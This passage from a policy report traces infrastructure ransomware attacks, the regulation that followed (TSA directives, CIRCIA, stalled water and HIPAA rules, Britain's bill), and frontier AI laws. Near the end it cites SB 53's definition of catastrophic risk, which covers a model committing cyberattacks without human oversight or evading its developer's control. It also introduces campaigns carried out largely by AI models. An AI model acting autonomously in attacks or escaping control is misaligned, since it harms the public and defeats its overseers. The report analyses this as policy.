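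Gas shortages gave officials a reason to use the TSA's existing powers over pipelines. Attacks on other industries in the same period did not lead to binding cybersecurity rules within weeks. In the fall of 2020, ransomware forced American hospitals to divert ambulances, and at the end of May 2021 another attack closed nine JBS beef plants in the United States. Meat plants had no counterpart to the TSA, and they reopened before most shoppers noticed a shortage. Hospitals had regulators, but the harm to patients was spread across many separate incidents. Pipelines had both public pressure and a regulator with legal authority, so these three cases cannot separate the effects of the two.

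Wood says the attack "galvanized" Congress and the executive branch, and lists the executive order, the directives and a later reporting law among the responses. That account holds up well for the directives under the four tests of a trigger. They came within weeks, and the GAO says the TSA issued them in response to the attack. The agency abandoned its long preference for voluntary guidelines, and the directives bound the same kind of company as the one whose defenses had failed.

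Some of the groundwork existed before the attack. The May directive measured companies against the TSA's earlier guidelines, and in April 2021 the administration had begun a voluntary 100-day program to improve the security of electric utilities, with plans to cover other industries afterwards. Without the attack, the government would probably have asked pipeline companies to take part voluntarily instead of issuing an order. A government that wanted to impose binding rules on another industry this quickly would need an agency that already had similar powers.

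### Cryptocurrency exchanges

The hackers demanded bitcoin, so the government also put pressure on the companies that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. In September 2021 the Treasury sanctioned a cryptocurrency exchange for the first time. The exchange, SUEX, operated mainly from Russia, and the Treasury said that more than 40 percent of its known transactions involved illicit actors. The Treasury also warned that companies helping victims pay a ransom could break the law if the money went to a sanctioned group. In guidance issued in October, it told the whole cryptocurrency industry to screen customers and transactions against the sanctions lists.

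These measures mostly enforced duties that already existed. Long before 2021, American exchanges had to identify their customers and report suspicious transfers. The Treasury had not sanctioned DarkSide, and Blount said Colonial's advisers checked this repeatedly before the company paid.

In some ways an exchange resembles a model provider more than a pipeline company does, because it sells a lawful service that criminals also buy. But bitcoin payments are recorded on a public ledger, while requests to an AI model are not. Investigators' ability to follow those payments helped the FBI recover Colonial's money and helped the Treasury calculate how much of SUEX's business was illicit.

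### The reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Biden signed on March 15, 2022, requires critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. It does not require them to improve their security. Congress also barred regulators from using the reports alone as grounds for enforcement, to encourage companies to be candid.

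The Colonial attack gave supporters of mandatory reporting an argument. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, had told senators he did not think Colonial would have contacted his agency if the FBI had not brought it in. Blount disputed this, saying that his company called the FBI within hours and that the FBI had promised to include CISA in a call that same day. Either way, CISA had no power to demand the information, and Senator Peters said at the hearing that he was working on a bill to change that.

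But proposals for mandatory reporting predated the attack. A commission set up by Congress had recommended it in 2020, and Brad Smith of Microsoft had asked senators for it in February 2021, after SolarWinds. Negotiators left the reporting bill out of the annual defense bill in December 2021. It passed three months later as part of a spending package, soon after the invasion of Ukraine had raised fears of Russian cyberattacks. Colonial and the other ransomware attacks of 2021 clearly contributed to the requirement to report ransom payments. For the law as a whole, Colonial was one of at least three events that helped it pass, and it was not enough on its own.

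The law could not take effect until CISA wrote the detailed rules, which has taken longer than Congress intended. In the spring of 2024, CISA published a proposal that it estimated would cover more than 316,000 organizations. Congress had given it 18 months from then, until the fall of 2025, to finish. CISA missed that deadline and reopened the proposal for comment in February 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). It planned public meetings for March and April but postponed them because of a lapse in homeland security funding, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026).

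CISA held the meetings in June and expected to finalize the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). In early September, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, were still predicting what the final version might contain, and on September 21 Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026) described it as unfinished. Utilities therefore had no duty under CIRCIA to report that summer's attacks on American water systems to CISA.

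### The permanent pipeline rule

The TSA's directives expire after about a year unless it renews them, so the agency set out to replace them with a permanent regulation. It published a proposal in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. The proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, would require certain pipeline and rail companies to run a cyber risk management program and some bus companies to report incidents. It would cover about 300 companies. David Pekoske, then the TSA's administrator, said in the announcement that the proposal built on the agency's collaboration with industry (TSA, 2024).

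Most of the pipeline requirements came from the directives, so technical difficulty is a less likely explanation for the delay. A permanent regulation has to go through public comment and a cost analysis, which the TSA could skip in an emergency. It also has to fit with other rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes complaints that the TSA's proposal, the CIRCIA rule and a Coast Guard rule for ports and ships overlap, with different definitions and deadlines for reporting the same incident.

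The pipeline rule was still a proposal in late June 2026, when the Congressional Research Service published its report. The TSA has continued to rely on the temporary measures. In a 2026 notice, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*, the agency sought approval to keep collecting incident reports and the names of cybersecurity coordinators, both of which it first required three weeks after the attack.

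## 2023 to 2025: why security rules for water and hospitals stalled

The pipeline directives needed regular renewal, but companies had to obey them. Federal agencies also tried to require cybersecurity checks for water systems in 2023 and to tighten the rules for the health sector around the start of 2025, but neither attempt had produced a rule in force by December 2026. In the meantime, hackers had shut down a controller at a Pennsylvania pumping station and cut off insurance payments to much of American health care. Nothing suggests that the hackers used AI in either attack.

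### The water memorandum

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates drinking water largely through the states. Every three to five years, state inspectors check each public water system's sources, pumps, treatment and management in a "sanitary survey." On March 3, 2023, the EPA told states in a memorandum that the existing survey regulations already required them to evaluate the cybersecurity of a system's operational technology. If inspectors found a significant weakness, the state had to make the utility fix it.

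The EPA called the memorandum an interpretation of existing regulations, so it did not ask for public comment first. The TSA had also skipped public comment, but it did so under its emergency powers.

On April 17, 2023, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked a federal appeals court to strike down the memorandum. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said it would raise water bills at a time of soaring inflation, according to ASDWA's *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023). Two utility associations, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), joined the case. The court suspended the memorandum on July 12 while it considered the arguments, and the EPA withdrew it on October 11. *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023) gave the litigation as the reason and encouraged states to review cybersecurity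 voluntarily. In March 2026 the EPA's website still encouraged states to do so.

The court never decided whether the memorandum was lawful. According to Regulatory Oversight's *EPA Withdraws Cybersecurity Rule for Public Water Systems* (2023), the states argued that Congress had limited cybersecurity requirements to large systems, and that the EPA could not change the content of a sanitary survey by memorandum. The first argument had a basis in a 2018 law, which requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, and exempts smaller ones.

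Some of the practical objections were weaker. The states said that surveys were too infrequent to catch new threats, but an inspector who comes every few years can still find an old default password. The associations worried that survey results would become public under state records laws and show hackers where to look. AWWA and NRWA's *Court pauses Cybersecurity Rule for AWWA, NRWA water utility members* (2023) also says that many states had no procedures for the reviews, so utilities risked violations they could not prepare for. These objections were good reasons to give states more time and money, but they did not show that utilities were safe without inspections.

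### Aliquippa

On November 25, 2023, about six weeks after the withdrawal, hackers shut down a device that regulated water pressure at a pumping station near Pittsburgh. The station belonged to the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, which serves about 22,000 people and had never had outside help with cybersecurity. An alarm alerted the crew, who quickly switched to manual operation, and customers noticed nothing, according to CBS News' *States and Congress wrestle with cybersecurity after Iran attacks Pittsburgh-area water authority*.

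The hackers chose the device, a programmable logic controller (PLC), because its maker, Unitronics, is Israeli. They left a message on the screen declaring all Israeli-made equipment a legitimate target. In CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, American and Israeli agencies attributed this and similar break-ins to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The agencies concluded that the hackers had probably got in because the controllers were exposed to the internet and still had the manufacturer's default password.

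The agencies told operators to change the password and disconnect the controllers from the public internet. But they wrote that secure design was "ultimately the responsibility of the device manufacturer," and urged manufacturers to stop shipping products with default passwords. Unitronics released an update on December 12 that makes users change the default password. In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command. No new federal law required utilities or manufacturers to change their practices.

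Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, told the Associated Press that the withdrawn rule could have "identified vulnerabilities that were targeted in recent weeks." That is possible, but most of the benefit would have come later, because the rule would have been less than nine months old when the attacks began and states survey only a fraction of their water systems each year.

Aliquippa was also large enough to fall under the 2018 law. That law requires utilities to assess their risks, write an emergency plan and certify to the EPA that they have done so, but it does not require them to fix the weaknesses they find. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the utilities it had inspected since September 2023 were violating these basic requirements.

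### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors, hospitals and insurers. It belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the country's largest health insurer. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, described the attack to senators in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024). On February 12, 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to log into a remote-access portal that, like Colonial's old VPN profile, did not require a second login factor. They moved through the network, copied data and, nine days after logging in, locked Change's systems with ransomware. UnitedHealth did not yet know how they had entered, so it immediately disconnected Change's data centers.

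Pharmacies had to submit claims manually, and medical practices went unpaid. In a March 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association, 94 percent of hospitals reported financial damage and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorize treatment. Almost all pharmacies could process claims again by March 7, but at the end of April Change was still handling about 86 percent of its earlier payment volume. By then UnitedHealth had advanced providers more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans.

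Witty decided to pay a $22 million ransom, according to The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*, but the extortion continued. The ransomware gang's leaders apparently kept the money instead of sharing it with the affiliate who had carried out the attack, and in April a second gang announced that it had the data and wanted to be paid too. In May UnitedHealth thought the breach might affect a third of Americans, as Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* reported. In 2025 the company raised the count to about 192.7 million people, well over half the population.

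Senate and House committees both questioned Witty on May 1, 2024, much more harshly than Congress had questioned Colonial's chief executive. Members asked why the portal had lacked a second login factor and what UnitedHealth was doing for hospitals that were still losing money, according to the AHA (2024). Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the Senate hearing, said the attack "could have been stopped with cybersecurity 101," Cybersecurity Dive reported. Wyden also blamed the company's size, since one break-in had disrupted care across the country, and The Spokesman-Review reported that some lawmakers wanted to break UnitedHealth up.

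Witty told the senators that UnitedHealth supported mandatory minimum security standards, with funding and training for institutions such as rural hospitals. He had reasons to be conciliatory, and UnitedHealth can afford such standards more easily than its smaller competitors can. Still, an embarrassed company was asking Congress for regulation. In September 2024, Wyden and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill with mandatory standards, yearly audits and $1.3 billion to help hospitals comply, but Congress did not pass it.

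Patients sued over their stolen data, and medical practices over payments they had not received. In June 2024 a federal judicial panel sent dozens of these cases to a single court in Minnesota. Nebraska's attorney general sued separately that December, accusing Change of poor security and of notifying victims too slowly. Such suits can make weak security expensive for one company, but they take years and do not set security requirements for others.

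### The evidence on deaths

The attack on Change Healthcare mostly delayed payments. When ransomware disables a hospital or a laboratory, patients can die, but it is hard to prove that the attack caused any particular death.

The best evidence is still the study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, which found higher mortality among Medicare patients who were already in the hospital when a ransomware attack began. About three in a hundred hospitalized Medicare patients normally die in the hospital, and the researchers estimated that this rose to about four during an attack. They estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, though this is fairly uncertain because it rests on a small number of extra deaths. The total for all ages is presumably higher.

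In Britain, a hospital trust has linked one death to a specific attack. On June 3, 2024, a ransomware gang disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in southeast London. Hospitals could no longer match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so the NHS appealed for donors with type O blood, which is safe for most recipients. The two worst-affected trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures. In June 2025, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigators identified several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

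The trust did not conclude that the patient would otherwise have lived. In 2020, ransomware closed an emergency department in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a dying woman to another city. German prosecutors faced the same difficulty and dropped their homicide investigation because they could not show that the delay had killed her. The confirmation from King's came a year after the attack on Synnovis, whereas Colonial's customers knew within days why they had no gasoline.

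### The health security rule

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) already had a binding security rule under HIPAA, the 1996 law that protects health data. The rule covers health care providers, insurers, claims processors such as Change, and their contractors. But it leaves many choices to each organization and does not explicitly require a second login factor.

HHS proposed a stricter version on December 27, 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* lists requirements for encryption, a second login factor, network separation, yearly penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) and yearly tests of incident response plans. HHS estimated the proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four.

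Change's portal would have violated the proposed rule. But HHS had announced in December 2023, two months before the attack, that it would update the existing rule, so the attack did not start the process. It did strengthen the case for an update and may have made the requirements stricter.

The Biden administration left office less than a month after making the proposal. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on it, and in December 2025 more than 100 health systems and other providers joined an association of health IT executives in asking the new administration to withdraw it. They objected to the cost and to deadlines they considered unreasonable.

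HHS has neither finalized nor withdrawn the proposal. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), the department moved the target date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions." The firm's lawyers suspect that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, notes that HIPAA updates have often been late and that delays are more likely without a binding deadline.

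Opposition to the details continues. In November 2026, the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* objected that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The association represents makers of medical-records software, which would have to meet those standards.

That same month HHS completed a different HIPAA rule, which will give patients faster access to their records (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). HHS had proposed it in January 2021. Health rules can evidently take almost six years even when HHS wants them, but HHS also chose to put this one ahead of security.

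### The operators' case

Utilities and hospitals argued mainly that they could not afford the rules. The United States has more than 50,000 water utilities, and most are local authorities that already struggle to pay for old pipes. A Pennsylvania legislator who represents the Aliquippa area told CBS News that the water authority there did not have the money. Small utilities also have few people who could carry out security requirements, and state inspectors had little experience checking compliance.

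The American Hospital Association also opposed mandatory requirements that treated hospitals as if they were to blame for the hackers' success, arguing that many attacks came through outside vendors. The Change Healthcare attack supports this point, since even a hospital with excellent security would have lost its payments.

In some states the dispute was partly about who should own the water supply. Private water companies backed bills in Pennsylvania and Maryland that would have forced public utilities to upgrade their pipes and cybersecurity. Public authorities saw the bills as a way to burden them with costs until they sold their systems to private companies, and the bills failed. New Jersey and Tennessee did pass laws that increased scrutiny of water systems' cybersecurity.

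Supporters of mandatory minimums replied that the voluntary approach had already failed. The EPA and independent analysts told CBS that it had brought little progress. Residents cannot switch to a water company with better security, so utilities feel little pressure from their customers to improve it. To address the problem of cost, Wyden proposed tougher standards for larger companies.

The water associations accepted part of this. AWWA backed a bill with more requirements for larger and more complex utilities, while NRWA wanted federal specialists to visit and help small ones. A later version of AWWA's plan, which two Republican congressmen introduced in April 2024, would have let an industry body write the rules under EPA oversight, much as NERC writes them for the power grid. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended.

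The operators had a strong case against a long list of unfunded requirements, but a much weaker one against a short list. A rule covering only default passwords and internet exposure would have stopped the Aliquippa attack at little cost. Legislators can also put the duty on manufacturers, as the European Union did in its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which will require most digital products sold there to be secure by default from December 2027.

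### Britain's bill

Britain has come closer to passing a law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would expand the 2018 regulations that already cover energy companies, water companies and larger health providers. It would add data centers and managed service providers, which run IT systems for other organizations. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, which the government has said could include companies that run diagnostic tests for the NHS, as Synnovis does.

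Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, opened the main House of Commons debate with the Synnovis attack of June 3, 2024, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The attack gave ministers a vivid example, but a previous government had already proposed in January 2022 to cover managed service providers and critical suppliers. A newly elected government announced the bill six weeks after the attack. It may have revived the plan sooner because of Synnovis, but it did not introduce the bill until November 12, 2025, and the Commons did not pass it until June 16, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

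Regulated organizations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that the requirement would cover breaches that have not yet disrupted a service. Data centers and IT providers would also have to warn customers probably harmed by an incident.

The government proposed additions to the bill while the House of Lords was considering it. Those proposed in August included a possible ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). On October 19 it put forward an amendment on AI cybersecurity incidents. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the purpose is to find out how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, but the government left the details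 to later regulations and consultation with industry. The amendment would extend a bill about operators and their IT suppliers to cover AI, but it does not yet settle what AI companies would have to do.

Some members of the Lords wanted the bill to go further. In September they debated personal liability for executives, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. In November a Lords committee called the government complacent and urged it to cover more organizations, Martin (2026) reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. Martin notes that the bill has taken more than five years to develop. It was near the end of its passage but not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' response on December 7.

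### Why Colonial was different

Colonial's shutdown caused a fuel shortage that millions of drivers could see, while Aliquippa's customers kept their water. That difference largely explains why Congress did so little about water. It does not explain why hospital rules stalled too, because the Change attack disrupted pharmacies and medical practices across the country, exposed most Americans' data and made legislators angrier than Colonial had.

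The agencies' legal powers explain more. The TSA could order pipeline companies to act and hear their objections afterwards. The EPA had to work through the states under regulations that did not mention cybersecurity, and it gave up when states sued. HHS had clear authority over health data, but it used the ordinary process of proposal and public comment, which gave opponents time to organize and left the rule unfinished when a new administration took office. The TSA's permanent pipeline rule has also stalled in that process, so the delay is not unique to hospitals.

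The number of companies also mattered politically. The TSA's directives bound only about 100 companies, whereas water utilities and health care providers operate in every congressional district. Many of them can plausibly say that a new requirement would take money away from providing clean water or patient care. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so legislators would hear few such complaints about a law that bound only them. Whether a regulator could act within weeks of an attack would depend on the powers it already had.

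## 2024 to 2026: infrastructure attacks as a defined harm in frontier AI laws

Legislators addressed infrastructure attacks in AI bills before any known AI-assisted attack had seriously damaged a power grid or water system. California's legislature passed one such bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower California law took effect in January 2026, and a New York law with the same definitions takes effect in January 2027. Both laws cover cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but probably not attacks by a hacker who uses a model as a tool. The European Union has been able to fine providers of the most capable models since August 2026.

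### SB 1047

The vetoed bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to expensive modified versions of them. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), included among its "critical harms" a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if a model carried out the attack or gave a person "precise instructions" for it. A separate clause covered equally serious harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime.

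Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and be able to shut the model down. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care that investigators could trace a model's actions back to it.

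An earlier version of the bill counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model," according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final bill instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. That test is easier to apply after an attack, because investigators can check whether the same instructions appear in a manual. It would have excluded harm caused by a hacker who asked a model for a controller's default password. But the exclusion covered only information, so it probably would not have excused the developer of a model that carried out the attack itself, even with well-known techniques.

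### The arguments and the veto

The dispute over the infrastructure clause was mostly about whether developers should be held responsible for what their users do. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that governments should regulate harmful applications of AI, not the general-purpose technology. OpenAI wrote that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers. Her objection was stronger in 2024, before anyone had documented an intrusion carried out largely by AI.

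Supporters replied that the bill demanded little. Wiener called it "reasonable, light-touch" at a news conference (Fortune, 2024). In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that reasonable care is the default standard in common law, and that developers would not have to prevent every harm. The *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill, emphasized that companies would write their own safety protocols and that harm from public information did not count. A campaign website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, added that many leading developers already did similar testing voluntarily.

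The opponents' strongest argument concerned open-weight models, because their developers cannot see what users do with them. SB 1047 would have required developers to take care over copies and many modified versions of their models, although they would have had to shut down only the models they controlled. The requirement to take care made more sense for hosted models, which providers can monitor.

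Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he noted that state agencies were already studying how AI might threaten California's infrastructure. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

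The point about small models is somewhat persuasive for hacking, because a cheap model that specialized in finding software flaws would have fallen below the bill's threshold. But the law Newsom signed a year later also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The point about settings applies poorly to misuse, because the hacker chooses the setting after the developer releases the model.

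### SB 53 and the question of human oversight

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. The group recommended a "trust, but verify" approach in its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, according to his office. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. The law doesn't require outside audits or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Unlike SB 1047, it also doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm,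 according to a later Assembly analysis.

The law is about "catastrophic risk." The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. It defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

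- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition does not mention critical infrastructure. For weapons, helping a person is enough to meet the definition, but the clause on cyberattacks has no equivalent wording. A court would probably treat that difference as deliberate, even though the law's opening findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of malicious use. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* also treats the clause as covering autonomous cyberattacks. The wording may be narrower because security staff ask models for much the same help as hackers do, which makes improper assistance hard to define.

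The law does not define how much supervision is "meaningful." A hacker who approves each command clearly supervises the model. It is less clear whether someone does so by typing one instruction and coming back three days later to find a utility disabled. California's attorney general could argue that nobody oversaw the attack, and the developer could reply that a person chose the target and could have stopped it. The more carefully a criminal directs a model, the less likely the attack is to fall under the law, even though careful direction may well make it more harmful.

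Drafters elsewhere have not solved this problem. Bill text from the Louisiana Legislature names critical infrastructure and covers a model that is "materially facilitating" a cyberattack, but it keeps the condition that there be no meaningful human oversight. That condition may exclude a model that helps a person carry out an attack, even though "materially facilitating" seems to describe such help.

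### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have required developers to report some events, such as the theft of a model, before anyone was hurt if the events showed an increased risk of critical harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* contrasts this with SB 53, which mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred.

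Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced most of the act with California's text. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and its human-oversight clause.

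It creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and charges large developers for its costs. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with transparency and incident-reporting requirements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European definition

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Its definition of a "serious incident," quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of several outcomes, including a death, serious harm to someone's health or to property, and "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure." A single death is enough, whether or not a person directed the system.

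The act uses this definition for two reporting duties. One applies to the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps control a water supply, and covers the AI a utility uses rather than the AI a hacker uses. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The other duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only the first duty.

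For model providers, the details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that doesn't sign still has to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets these deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models:

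| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even indirectly. The provider can leave gaps in its first report as long as it says what is missing. It then has to update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

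The code also requires providers to assess the risk of "cyber offence" before they release a model, including the possibility that the model will significantly lower the barriers for human attackers.

The AI Office could not enforce any of this until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order a provider to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The amendments that postponed the high-risk rules did not delay these powers.

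### One attack under four laws

Suppose a person uses a hosted frontier model to disable a regional water system for ten days. Three people die, and the damage comes to $600 million. The provider finds the attacker's requests in its logs. The table assumes that the attack happens where each law applies, that the model is large enough to be covered, that New York's law has taken effect, and that SB 1047 was not vetoed.

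| Law | Status in December 2026 | Threshold met? | Provider's first report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Yes | 72 hours, to the attorney general | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, plus damages |
| SB 53 | In force | No | None required | $1 million, if the provider broke its own framework |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | No | None required | $1 million on the same condition, $3 million for a repeat |
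| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | 5 days under the code, or 2 if the disruption is irreversible | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Under SB 1047, the damage alone would have been enough to qualify, though the three deaths probably would not have counted as "mass casualties," which the bill left undefined. The model would also have had to carry out the attack or give precise instructions that were not reasonably available elsewhere. Even then, the attorney general would have had to show that the provider violated the law, for example by failing to take reasonable care. If training the model had used $1 billion worth of computing, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million, and the attorney general could also have sought damages and punitive damages.

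The attack is too small to meet SB 53's definition, and it would be excluded anyway because a person directed it. The loss that counts under SB 53 may be even smaller than the total, because the law counts only damage to or loss of property, and much of the cost of ten days without water would be lost business. Ten days without clean water could also make more than 50 people seriously ill, which would meet the casualty threshold, but the human-oversight clause would still exclude the attack.

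If the attacker had let the model work alone and the harm had been large enough, the provider would have had 15 days to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people were still in imminent danger, it would have had to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's law has the same 24-hour rule but allows only 72 hours for the ordinary report.

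A provider could still face a penalty in either state for breaking its own safety framework. If the framework said the company would monitor accounts for attacks on infrastructure and it did not, the attorney general could sue. But a $1 million penalty is one six-hundredth of the damage in the example, and a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less in its framework. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The provider in the example would presumably blame the attacker, and also the utility if it had left a default password in place. Neither law specifies what victims could recover in an ordinary lawsuit.

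In Europe, the deaths alone meet the definition. The two-day reporting deadline is less certain to apply, because the water came back after ten days and the disruption may not count as irreversible. It is more likely to count if the attacker destroyed pumps that the utility had to replace. A careful provider would report within two days anyway, since under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The fine would be for breaking a duty under the act, such as by failing to assess the risk properly or hiding the incident. For a provider with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, the same amount as the damage.

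All of these deadlines depend on the provider finding out about the incident. The provider of a hosted model may learn of it from its own logs or from investigators, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs. The European code tells providers to check police reports, news coverage and social media for incidents, though these are of little use if nobody knows which model the attacker used.

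### How quickly the definitions could change

Of the regulators in the example, only the AI Office could already require a report and order the provider to make changes. California would first have to amend SB 53. That law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, not to the clause on human oversight. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, but it would probably need the legislature to change what counts as a catastrophic risk.

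California legislators would at least have a text ready, as Congress had its reliability bills ready when the 2003 blackout happened. They could restore SB 1047's wording on precise instructions and lower the thresholds. New California laws ordinarily take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). To take effect sooner, a bill generally needs a two-thirds vote unless legislators attach it to the budget. Federal law could also override the state's rules, as SB 53 explicitly states.

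Moses reports that on September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether to require independent audits, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Two days after the deadline for those recommendations, on November 18, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Wider incident reporting could bring the example within California's rules, but only if it includes attacks that a person directs.

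## November 2025 to February 2026: the first intrusions carried out largely by AI

Less than two months after California enacted SB 53, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign carried out largely by its Claude model. In early 2026, researchers recovered the records of a hacker who had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models inside a Mexican water utility. Neither intrusion is known to have interrupted a service. Hackers did stop a turbine and ruin control equipment in Poland in December 2025, but investigators found only one small sign of AI in that attack.

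### The campaign Anthropic disclosed

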